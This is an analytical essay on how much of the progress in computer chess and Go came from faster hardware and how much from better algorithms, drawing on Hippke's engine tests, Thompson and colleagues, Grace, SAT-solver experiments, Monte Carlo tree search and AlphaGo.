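A 1995 computer was fast enough to run Stockfish 8 but too slow for the testing used to develop it, so the overhang does not mean that somebody in 1997 could have written the engine. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of fast games and keep the changes that win more. The fastest processor in Hippke's list, from 2021, runs Stockfish more than 10,000 times as fast as the 1995 Pentium, so a day of this testing on the newer machine would have taken the older one about 30 years.

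### Old engines at modern speeds

Christiano also wanted to see old engines run on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested two pairs of engines, the closer being Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021. For each year, Hippke chose a processor that cost less than $1,000. The 2021 processor ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as the 2013 one, but Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power (between 30 and 35) to equal Stockfish 13. The new hardware therefore supplied three of the five doublings in computing power that the old engine needed.

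Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the computing power. The two versions are 379 points apart in the CCRL ratings, so Hippke credited faster computers with half of the progress. They are 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's tests, which would lower that share to 30%. He concluded that computing power explains 30–50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

This probably gives computing power too much credit. Both gaps compare the engines on equal hardware, so they measure only the improvement in software and leave out the gain from faster computers. If the faster processor added 189 points to the 379, hardware supplied a third of the 568-point total. Counting in doublings gives hardware a similar share, 38%, with three doublings from hardware and five from software. Hippke ran these tests only at 30 seconds per game or less and assumed that longer games would give the same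 result.

For a longer interval, Hippke needed an engine from the 1990s. He and Christiano preferred Fritz, a leading commercial engine of the time, but its early versions could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, which its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted to do so. Rebel lost all 1,000 games of a trial run against Stockfish, so the gap between them could not be estimated. Hippke then rented an 18-core server and played 1,911 games. Rebel won none and drew 18, all with the white pieces, which puts it 941 points behind Stockfish 13, with a margin of error of 63.

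Stockfish 13 has a rating of 3630 at this speed, which puts Rebel at 2689 on the modern server. In 1996, Rebel had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, so the newer hardware raised its rating by 274 points. Hippke estimated that the server had about 200 times the computing power of the Pentium. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server is 1,215 points, so the extra computing power accounts for 23% of it.

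The ratings of 2415 and 3630 come from different lists. If ratings on the Swedish list, the source of Rebel's rating, were up to 100 points too high or too low relative to the CCRL, the share attributed to computing power could be anywhere from 16% to 28%.

The factor of 200 is also doubtful. It comes from dividing 17.5 million positions per move on the server by 90,000 in the games behind the 1996 rating. But each core examined about 1.5 million positions a second and had about two seconds per move, which allows only about 3 million. The figure of 90,000 looks too low, because the Swedish testers allowed about three minutes per move, enough for even Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium to examine over a million positions. Rebel therefore probably had much less than 200 times the computing power per move that it had in the earlier games, mainly because it had much less time. With three minutes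 per move on the server, it would probably have closed more of the gap.

### Why there is no fixed percentage

By Hippke's figures, computing power accounts for about half of the improvement over 8 years and about a quarter over 25. He attributed the difference to diminishing returns, which the Stockfish 8 table shows. Each doubling adds hundreds of points for an engine that examines a few thousand positions per move, but fewer than 20 for one that examines 10 million.

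He fitted this curve with the logarithm of a logarithm, which means that going from 10 doublings to 20 adds as many points as going from 20 to 40. If hardware provides the same number of doublings every decade, any given engine gains fewer points from it each decade. Over a longer period, a larger share of the progress has to come from new engines.

Whether hardware or software mattered more also depends on the level of play. Christiano later used Hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would have won that championship with about 50 times less computing power. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning it by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 level of play. Software mattered more for reaching the 2015 level, because no realistic amount of computing power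 would have brought the old engines up to it.

Hippke's Rebel tests fall between these two cases. He found that Rebel searching 16 million positions per move was about as strong as Stockfish 13 searching 20,000, so Rebel needed about 800 times as many.

| Level of play | Old and new engines | How much more computing power the old engine needs |
|---|---|---|
| World computer champion of 1995 | Fritz and Stockfish 8 | about 50 times |
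| Rebel 6 on a modern computer (about 2690) | Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | about 800 times |
| Stockfish 13 on a modern computer (3630) | Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | more than 10,000 times |

The last figure is an extrapolation. Chess programmers often assume that an engine gains about 70 points each time its computing power doubles. At that rate, Rebel would need more than 13 doublings to make up 941 points, or about 11,000 times the computing power. Because the gain per doubling shrinks, the true factor is probably much larger, but nobody has run Rebel at such speeds. The table combines different engines and relies on a good deal of estimation, but the factor rises so steeply that moderate errors would not change the pattern.

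This is the adaptation that Christiano was looking for. Stockfish's developers test changes in games of about 30 seconds on modern processors, where the engine searches millions of positions per move. Hippke suspected that nobody tunes an engine for much slower play, so its strength there is a by-product. Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below that at about 1 million. The point at which extra speed starts to bring smaller gains therefore depends on the engine as well as the game.

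Measurements of progress in language models may have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more when developers use more computing power.

### The statistical estimate

Hippke's experiments suggest a much smaller role for computing power than the statistical study by Thompson and colleagues, in which computing power explained 88% of the variation among chess programs. Thompson's study also covered 104 Go programs from 1990 onwards. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with similar Elo gains in Go (246 points) and chess (242), but computing power explained only 49% of the variation among the Go programs.

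Methods improved alongside hardware, so the 88% includes some of their effect. Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 40 points to a chess program's rating, that computing power doubles every two years, and that better methods add another 20 points a year. Ratings then rise by 80 points every two years, half from each cause. A statistician who knows only the ratings and the computing power will find a gain of 80 points per doubling, twice the true figure. Computing power will also appear to explain nearly all of the variation in ratings, because the two rise together.

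According to Thompson and colleagues, chess programs gained 37.6 rating points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. At those rates, programs gained about 265 points per tenfold increase in computing power, close to the paper's estimate of 242. The estimate is therefore little more than one trend divided by the other, and it would have been much the same if better algorithms had produced most of the gain.

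They defend their causal interpretation with engineers' experiments, such as letting a weather forecast run for two hours instead of one. They also argue that organizations have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for faster computers, which would make little sense if the computers did not improve results.

Neither argument shows how much of the 88% was caused by computing power. They acknowledge in a footnote that the spending argument is weak for chess after 1997, because the cost of the hardware used by chess programs peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. They infer that chess programmers may since have taken less care to prove that extra computing power was worth its price.

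In a supplement they tried a stricter test, comparing the change in strength from one program to the next with the change in computing power, which removes the shared upward trend. The gain per tenfold increase in computing power fell only from 246 to 209 points for Go, but from 242 to 93 for chess, where computing power explained just 3% of the variation in the changes. Most of the chess result therefore depends on the shared trend. Computing power may still have mattered substantially in chess, because ratings from a few games are noisy and programmers may need years to exploit a faster machine.

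In their conclusion they credit half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". This counts software that suits faster computers, Christiano's third cause, as hardware progress. Much of the disagreement between 88% and 23% is about how to classify that software. Hippke counted it as algorithmic improvement because his experiment compares whole engines and cannot separate it out.

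### Evidence from outside chess

Dividing the credit for progress between hardware and algorithms is also a problem in other fields, some of which have good records. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared gains from the two in logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling problems, and machine learning. She concluded that algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

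For chess, she found a gain of about 50 points a year over four decades and judged that hardware could account for about half of it. Her evidence for the software half included two versions of the engine Rybka, from 2006 and a few years later, which differed by about 200 points on equivalent hardware. She also criticized an older calculation that assumed each extra ply was worth 200 points and so credited hardware with all the progress from 1978 to 1989, which she found implausible.

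The Swedish rating list shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of hardware and software. AI Impacts, in *Historic trends in chess AI*, found that ratings on this list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary improvement. Grace traced the jump to two changes at about the same time. The testers moved to computers with twice the speed and four times as many processor cores, and a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average engine gained 120 points from the new machines. The rest of the jump probably came from the new Rybka, because two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed large jumps.

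Some of Grace's other cases favor algorithms more strongly. In one type of planning problem, better methods had produced a 3,300-fold speedup by 2004, compared with 1,600-fold from hardware. In simulations of magnetic materials, hardware improved performance by a factor of about a thousand between 1970 and 1995, while better methods contributed another factor of ten million. But Grace warns that researchers often report such figures because they are impressive, and that the physics examples came from a document arguing for more funding. She trusts competitions more, because the organizers choose the problems before they know the results.

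Critics of Christiano's proposal also objected that chess is a biased choice. It has a long record because progress was slow and steady, while in other problems a single discovery has cut the required computing power by many orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that he knew of very few such discoveries in problems people already cared about, and that the remedy was to study more fields.

Researchers have also run old and new logic solvers on both old and new computers. These programs solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, among other things. In 2020 Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15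 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver from each period solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. The credit is hard to divide, though, because hardware's share depends on the order of the upgrades. Together, the new computer and new solvers raised the number of problems solved from 73 to 195, a gain of 122. Upgrading the computer first adds 20 problems, so hardware gets 16% of the credit. Upgrading the solvers first adds 33, which leaves 89 problems, or 73% of the gain, for hardware.

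Neither order of upgrading is more correct. The two upgrades produced a total of 53 extra solutions when made separately and 122 when made together, so more than half of the gain required both. Hsu believed that Deep Blue's gains also depended on combining speed with chess knowledge.

The choice of problems may have helped the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues rejected one set as too easy and avoided others whose problems were too large for the old computer. The set they chose drew on competitions from 2009 and 2012. Developers had used it widely to tune their solvers, but a solver from 2003 could not have benefited. The number of problems solved within 15 minutes is also a crude measure, since a solver that needs 16 minutes gets no credit.

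### Engines for very small computers

*The future of computer chess* (Zhukov, 2025), an October 2025 discussion on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers, includes the result of a match between Fruit 2.1, one of the strongest engines of 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Both ran on one core of a 2020 processor. Fruit had 1,000 times as much thinking time but still lost heavily. At that level of play, fifteen years of software improvements were worth more than a 1,000-fold increase in computing power, or about ten doublings. This fits the bottom row of the table of old and new engines, where the older engine needed more than 10,000 times as much computing power to reach a modern standard.

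Zhukov also quoted an unattributed estimate that Stockfish 17.1 plays better than any human at about 100 positions a second. Someone had run the older Stockfish 6 at about 1,000 positions a second on a 386, a type of processor from the 1980s. Stockfish 17.1 runs at about 35% of Stockfish 6's speed, so it would search about 350 positions a second on a 386. By the same reasoning, a still older 286 might be just fast enough to match the best players, but it would have far too little memory for Stockfish's neural network.

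Chris Whittington, who wrote engines for the simple 8-bit computers of the 1980s, thought this last point undermined the whole argument. Modern engines keep large tables in memory, and much of their information about a position comes from the first milliseconds of a search. He believed that some of the progress was purely algorithmic, but that hardware made most of it possible. Another member, Thorsten Czub, suggested a test. If the new algorithms are really better, somebody should be able to fit them into 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory and beat Schröder's engine for a 5 MHz chess computer of the early 1990s, which was rated 1950.

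Nobody has taken up that challenge, but a recent contest came close on program size. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) and Google ran the Efficient Chess AI Challenge from late 2024 to February 2025, for engines that play well without powerful computers. Pope reported on the same forum, in *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge*, that the top five teams shared $50,000. Another member summarized the limits as 64 kilobytes for the program, 5 megabytes of working memory, one processor core and ten seconds per move.

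According to Zhukov, the winner was Minifish, an engine that includes a neural network and compresses to less than 64 kilobytes. He also cites ice4, which fits in 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3151, about 300 points above Kasparov's peak. A program that plays chess at this level can therefore be very small, and a home computer of the mid-1990s had at least as much memory as the contest allowed. These results answer part of Whittington's objection, but not the part about speed, because the contest ran on modern processors. They also don't show how much computation it took to find such compact programs.

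The 8-bit challenge may remain untried because there is no market for the result. Uri Blass, another forum member, guessed that modern knowledge could add at least 200 points to Schröder's engine on the same hardware, but that no programmer would do the work without pay.

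## Go from 1970 to 2016: decades of faster computers, then two new methods

Faster computers helped every generation of chess engines at least somewhat. The same computers helped Go programs very little before 2006, because nobody had an algorithm that could use the decades of growth in computing power.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, which is an extra stone the weaker player places before the game starts.

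### Why the chess recipe failed

The usual explanation for Go's difficulty for computers is its number of possible moves. After one move by each side there are 400 possible positions in chess and 361 × 360, or about 130,000, in Go. Deep Blue examined about 40 billion positions per move. In Go, with 200 moves to choose from and the best possible ordering for alpha-beta pruning, that many positions would cover about nine plies of a game that usually lasts 250.

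Bouzy and Cazenave (2001), in *Computer Go*, argued that the size of the search tree was not the main obstacle. By the estimates they used, solving Go on a 9 × 9 board, a popular short version of the game, would take a tree of about 10^85 positions, against 10^123 for chess. Yet four years after Deep Blue's victory, the best 9 × 9 programs were still much weaker than people. Bouzy and Cazenave rejected the explanation that programmers had neglected the small board, and blamed the evaluation function.

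A chess program can score a position reasonably well by counting pieces, but all stones in Go are alike. A stone's worth depends on whether its group will survive, and that can depend on stones across the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it.

Bouzy and Cazenave described the simplest evaluation of a Go position, which gives +1 for each black stone and each empty point with only black neighbors, and −1 for the white equivalents. This score is correct only when the board is almost full. People stop after about 250 moves because they agree on who owns each area. A program had to play about 720 moves before the score was reliable, and no search could reach that far.

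Go programmers therefore tried to build the players' agreement into the evaluation. A typical program joined stones into groups, estimated how many eyes each group could make, compared it with the enemy groups around it, and assigned dead groups to the opponent before counting. Some of these steps needed small searches, for example to check whether two strings of stones could connect if the opponent moved first, so evaluation was slow. One mistake about a large group could also ruin the score. *The Way to Go*, an editorial in the ICGA Journal from the early 2000s, counted more than a dozen doctoral theses and over 50 tournament programs in three decades, and noted that nobody had found a reasonably good evaluation function for complex positions.

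### Thirty years of hand-built knowledge

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program that could beat a human player, an absolute beginner, for a thesis he completed in 1970. In his program, each stone spread influence over the points around it, and the influence faded with distance. Later programs kept this idea but changed how the influence faded. David Fotland's Many Faces of Go reduced it in proportion to distance, while Ken Chen's Go Intellect halved it with every step.

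Zobrist also gave every possible move a random number and combined the numbers of the moves played into a short code for each position. Chess programmers adopted this method from Go so that their programs could look up positions they had already searched, which made brute-force search more efficient.

In the 1970s Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox wrote Interim.2, which divided the board into zones and reasoned about groups of stones. It beat a 22 kyu player. Programs of the late 1980s, such as Goliath, relied on pattern libraries to recognize typical shapes and suggest moves. The best programs of the 1990s combined these methods with many small searches for captures and connections.

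By 1993 Many Faces of Go was rated 12 kyu on an internet server, the level of a casual player. Opponents who knew a program's weaknesses could do far better than such ratings imply. In 1998 Martin Müller, a Go programmer and strong amateur, gave Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and still won. In 2003 Go++, another leading program, beat a 5 kyu amateur after receiving a nine-stone handicap. That result suggests a strength of about 14 kyu, although a single game is weak evidence.

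A large prize did not speed up progress. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that beat trainee professionals, including over a million US dollars for a win without handicap. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, programs had won only the prizes for handicaps of 11 stones or more by the time the sponsorship ended. Grace found that the programs in these matches improved by a little under one stone a year. The handicap record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period.

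Computers became something like a hundred times faster over the same period. The British Go Association judges that the extra speed was still of no use to Go programmers in 2006, because their best algorithms "did not scale well". A chess program with a simple evaluation function corrects many errors by looking further ahead, but a Go program that mistook a dead group for a living one usually did so on a faster machine too, because the mistake came from its rules. Extra speed allowed more local searches, but these did not improve the program's evaluation of the whole board.

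Adding rules did not work well either. New rules interacted unexpectedly with old ones, and Bouzy and Helmstetter (2004) described knowledge-based Go programs as very difficult to improve. Thirty years of hand-built expertise had produced only programs that played like weak amateurs, so skeptics of that approach were right about Go in this period, as were skeptics of computing power.

### Judging a position by random play

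Nobody could score an unfinished game of Go, but because a finished game is easy to score, a program can play random moves for both sides until the game ends, count the result, repeat this many times and take the average. Enzenberger (2004), in *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*, traces this idea to work by Abramson in 1990, which proposed scoring positions in any game by the expected result of random play. Programmers call each random game a playout, and methods based on random sampling are called Monte Carlo methods.

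Bernd Brügmann, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute of Physics in Munich, applied the idea to Go. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) describes his program Gobble, which kept a list of moves for each player. It ranked each move by the average result of the playouts in which that player had made it at any stage, and later playouts tried the highest-ranked moves earlier. Apart from the rules, the only Go knowledge in the program was not to fill in one of a group's last two eyes.

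Gobble played 9 × 9 Go at about 25 kyu, better than a human beginner. It could sometimes beat a version of Many Faces of Go rated 16 kyu with two or three handicap stones, a large advantage on a small board. Brügmann's personal computer, which had a 286 processor, took about a minute to play the several hundred games Gobble needed to choose one move, while an IBM workstation took a few seconds.

Gobble's weakness was that it ignored the order of moves. It gave a move the same credit whether a player made it immediately or thirty moves later, so it could not identify moves that were good only as answers to other moves. Brügmann proposed keeping separate averages for each move after each possible previous move, then after each sequence of two moves, and so on. He noted that with long enough sequences the method would become a complete search of the game tree.

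Brügmann put off evaluating sequences of moves because he could not play enough games. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. If results vary by about 100 points, as he assumed, finding the average to within one point takes about 10,000 games. Dividing a few hundred games among sequences of moves would have left almost none for each sequence.

Coulom recalled in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that other programmers did not take Gobble seriously. But Bouzy and Cazenave reported that by 2001 a very simple Monte Carlo program was beating far more complicated ones on the 9 × 9 board.

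### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a computer scientist at the University of Lille, combined playouts with a search tree in his program Crazy Stone. In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a similar method with a mathematical analysis. People now call the family of methods Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds its tree one playout at a time, in four steps:

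1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree, choosing at each position by a formula that balances success so far against lack of testing.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** From there it plays random or nearly random moves to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It records the result at every position it passed through in the tree.

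Kocsis and Szepesvári took their selection formula from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler must divide plays among machines with unknown odds. Their version, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

*W* / *N* + *c* × √(ln *t* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of playouts the move has received, *W* is how many of them its player won, and *t* is the number of playouts for all moves in that position. The constant *c* sets how much the program explores. The left-hand term is the move's win rate, and the right-hand term is a bonus for moves with few playouts.

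Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, illustrates the formula with 30 playouts divided among three moves. With *c* = 1, the calculation is:

| Black's move | Playouts won | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| B | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| C | 14 of 15 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 1.41 |

The next playout goes to C. B ranks above A despite its lower win rate, because the program has tested it less. If C kept winning 93% of its playouts, it would receive about fifty more before the formula selected B again.

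The program then applies the same formula to White's replies to C, using White's wins. Suppose White has won one of five playouts after reply C1, none of five after C2 and none of four after C3. (The remaining playout for C started directly from that position.) The totals are 0.94, 0.74 and 0.82, so the program chooses C1, which has the highest total. It adds one of Black's untried answers to the tree and runs a playout, which White wins. White has now won two of six playouts after C1, and Black has won 14 of 16 after C. The total for C becomes 1.34, still the highest among Black's moves.

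If C1 is a strong reply, White will keep winning after it, and the formula will choose it in more and more of the playouts for C. Black's win rate for C then falls until A or B has a higher one. The averages therefore approach the minimax result, even though the program only counts wins. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT settles on the best move if the number of playouts grows without limit. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) instead uses a rule that shifts gradually from the average towards the minimax value as playouts accumulate.

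The method needs no evaluation function, and it looks much further ahead along good lines than along bad ones. A faster computer runs more playouts, and each playout improves the estimates, so Go programmers could at last make use of extra computing power.

Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 tournament at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. MoGo, by a French group that included Sylvain Gelly and Yizao Wang, won on the full board in 2007. When Fotland rebuilt Many Faces of Go around tree search, the program became five stones stronger. At the earlier pace of about one stone a year, that gain would have taken about five years.

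Domain knowledge still helped, but it played a smaller role. Crazy Stone used about 30,000 automatically generated patterns of stones to make its playouts more realistic and to discard unpromising branches of the tree. In 1993, Brügmann had suggested adding patterns to the playouts, arguing that stronger play would make their results more representative.

### What a doubling was worth

Grace collected experiments that varied the number of playouts per move. Each doubling added roughly 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels, so a program won about 65% of its games against a copy with half the computing power. In one 2008 test, MoGo with 64 playouts per move was about as strong as FatMan with 1,024. MoGo's better software therefore made up for a 16-fold difference in playouts, or four doublings, even though the two programs were of the same type.

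She concluded that hardware could account for about half of the progress in Go over three decades. But her experiments tested only Monte Carlo programs, and the earlier knowledge-based programs gained far less from faster hardware. Her estimate is plausible for the years after 2006 but overstates hardware's share of the progress in the decades before. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power also rose quickly in those earlier decades.

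Matches against professionals show the same mixture. In 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer and given nine handicap stones, beat an 8-dan professional. That year Crazy Stone, running on a personal computer with eight processor cores and given eight stones, beat a 4-dan professional. In March 2012 Yoji Ojima's program Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a former top player, with five stones and then with four. The British Go Association cautions that professionals may not have taken these exhibitions very seriously.

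Progress then slowed. Crazy Stone lost a match without handicap to the German amateur champion Franz-Josef Dickhut in 2014, though it won one game. Zen also lost to him in October 2015, by three games to one.

### Could the method have worked in the 1990s?

Tree search was decades old by 1990, Abramson had proposed scoring positions by random play, and Brügmann had described how to combine the two. The simple form of the slot-machine formula dates from 2002, but mathematicians had published related rules in the 1980s, and Crazy Stone won in 2006 without the formula. The theory needed to write a program like Crazy Stone therefore already existed in 1993.

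The hardware was a more serious limit. Brügmann's timings, a few hundred games in a few seconds, work out to about 100 games per second on a 1993 workstation. If speed doubled every 18 months to two years, a comparable machine in 2006 would have been roughly 90 to 400 times faster, so a move that took ten seconds in 2006 would have needed between 15 minutes and a little over an hour in 1993. That would have been too slow for a tournament, but fast enough to show on a 9 × 9 board that the method worked. A parallel supercomputer of the time, with hundreds of processors, could have played at normal speed, since separate processors can run separate playouts.

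The full board would have been much harder. The eight-core computer that ran Crazy Stone in 2008 was perhaps 200 times faster than a good personal computer of 1997, a difference of seven or eight doublings. If each doubling adds 100 Elo points, or about one rank, the program would have been seven or eight ranks weaker on the 1997 computer. Crazy Stone was around 1 dan in 2008, so it would have played at about 7 or 8 kyu in 1997, only slightly better than the knowledge-based programs of the time. It might have been weaker still, because each doubling matters more when playouts are scarce.

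Programmers also needed computing power to develop the method. To find out whether a change to the playouts raised the win rate from 50% to 53%, they had to play a thousand or more games. A 9 × 9 game lasts about 60 moves, so at 15 minutes per move, a thousand games would have taken one workstation nearly two years.

There was therefore a hardware overhang of perhaps five to ten years in 9 × 9 Go, but little or none on the full board. The hardware did not automatically produce the algorithm, since Gobble came close to it and was in print for years while others improved their rule-based programs. But Coulom, Kocsis and Szepesvári, and the French group arrived at similar methods at almost the same time, when ordinary computers had become fast enough for them to work well. Both observations fit the claim that computing power sets the pace of discovery, if the timing can vary by several years.

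### AlphaGo's two networks

In October 2015, the same month Zen lost to Dickhut, the program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, five games to none. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published AlphaGo's design in *Nature* the following January. AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search but replaced much of the random sampling with two deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numbers.

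The policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on an internet server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. Hand-built inputs, such as the number of empty points next to each group, contributed little, since the network reached 55.7% with only the board and the previous moves as input.

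DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Monte Carlo program, without looking ahead.

The value network estimates who will win from a given position, providing the evaluation function that Go programmers had failed to write. When DeepMind trained it on positions from the human games, it memorized the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and used only one position from each. One call to the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the improved policy network, and it took 15,000 times less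 computation.

During a game, AlphaGo scored each move by its average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus was proportional to the policy network's probability for the move, and it shrank as the search visited the move more often. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate and the result of one fast playout. The original policy network worked better for the bonus than the improved one, possibly because human players consider a wider variety of good moves.

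### The published tests

DeepMind measured what each part contributed by switching parts off and playing the versions against one another on a single machine with 48 processors and eight graphics chips.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
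| Search and playouts only, no networks | 1457 |

The two networks together added 1,433 rating points to a plain Monte Carlo search, and the search added 1,373 to the policy network. On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1929 and Fan Hui 2908. AlphaGo's search without the networks was weaker than existing programs, so DeepMind did not win by writing a better conventional program.

The single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A distributed version, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, won 77% of its games against the single machine and had a rating of 3140. Using about 22 times as many graphics chips therefore added 250 points, or between 50 and 60 per doubling. An increase to 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips added only 28 more points. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo still had a rating of 2181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone.

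Given these figures, the hardware used during play is unlikely to explain the leap. Even if each doubling of computing power had kept adding 100 points, Crazy Stone would have needed about ten doublings, or a thousand times as much power, to close the 961-point gap with the single-machine version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo's eight graphics chips let it do perhaps several dozen times as much arithmetic as Crazy Stone.

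Computing power mattered much more in training. DeepMind used 50 graphics chips for about three weeks to train the original policy network, one day to improve it through self-play, and another week to train the value network. A single chip, performing roughly five trillion operations a second, would have needed about 1,450 days to do the same work. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could perform about one trillion operations a second, so the final training runs alone would have taken it about twenty years, not counting the experiments that led to the design. AlphaGo's method could not have worked in the 1990s, even if somebody had described it exactly.

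Parts of DeepMind's method already existed. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM used self-play to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that played backgammon about as well as the best people. Researchers tried similar training in Go, and Bouzy and Cazenave considered it the quickest way to get a program of average strength, but no stronger. In 2008, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair used small networks to predict Go experts' moves and were right somewhat more than a third of the time. Larger networks, faster chips and millions of recorded games raised that figure. In the same month that DeepMind published its program, Facebook published one that combined a network and search in a similar way.

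In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in Seoul and won four games to one. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee almost 600 points above the one that had beaten Fan five months earlier. The newer version ran on Google's own neural network chips, but DeepMind had also enlarged and retrained the networks, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much of the gain came from the chips.

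Thompson and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They multiplied a hundredfold improvement in chips by a 75-fold increase in the number of processors. The estimate is rough, because they appear to have added together hardware from different versions of AlphaGo, and they counted each neural network chip as equal to 16 of Deep Blue's processors. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. It used its computing power to judge each position and choose which ones to examine, as human players do, and it learned much of this from records of human games. Only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, showed whether a program could manage without those records.

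### How the forecasts fared

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. A computer did so less than nineteen years later. His forecast was reasonable for the programs of the time, which gained little from faster hardware, but it did not account for a new kind of program.

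In the same year John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him by the end of 2010. He won the bet comfortably against Many Faces of Go, then lost a return match to Zen in early 2012.

Hsu wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years by the same sort of intensive search that had worked in chess. He got the date right but not the method. That same year, McCarthy cited Go as the case in which computation had failed to substitute for understanding. This was true of the programs he knew, but programs using tree search were already starting to replace them.

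Coulom, who knew the strongest programs better than almost anyone, guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional without handicap might take another ten years. That was reasonable given the matches against Dickhut, but the cruder method of extending the trend in handicaps would have given a better forecast. Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, and programs had been gaining about one stone a year, which points to an even match in March 2016, the month in which Lee Sedol lost. As with the chess ratings that pointed to 1997, this forecast would have been right partly by luck, because Monte Carlo programs had fallen behind the trend by 2015 and it took a different method to catch up.

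## AlphaZero and Stockfish: chess knowledge learned by computation

DeepMind's AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (October 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero started from random play and went on to win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Two months later, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess, where programmers had been adding knowledge by hand for decades.

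### How self-play trains a network

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs, instead of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move (**p**) and an estimate of the result (*v*), from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program's Monte Carlo tree search uses **p** to decide which moves to examine and *v* to judge new positions, without playing random games to the end.

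Training repeats the same cycle millions of times:

1. The program plays a game against itself and searches before every move.
2. For each position, it records the share of the search that went to each move (**π**), and at the end it records the result of the game (*z*).
3. It adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*.
4. It plays new games with the adjusted network.

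The cycle works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network predicts good moves, the search checks them by looking ahead, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search would choose. The next search then starts from better predictions.

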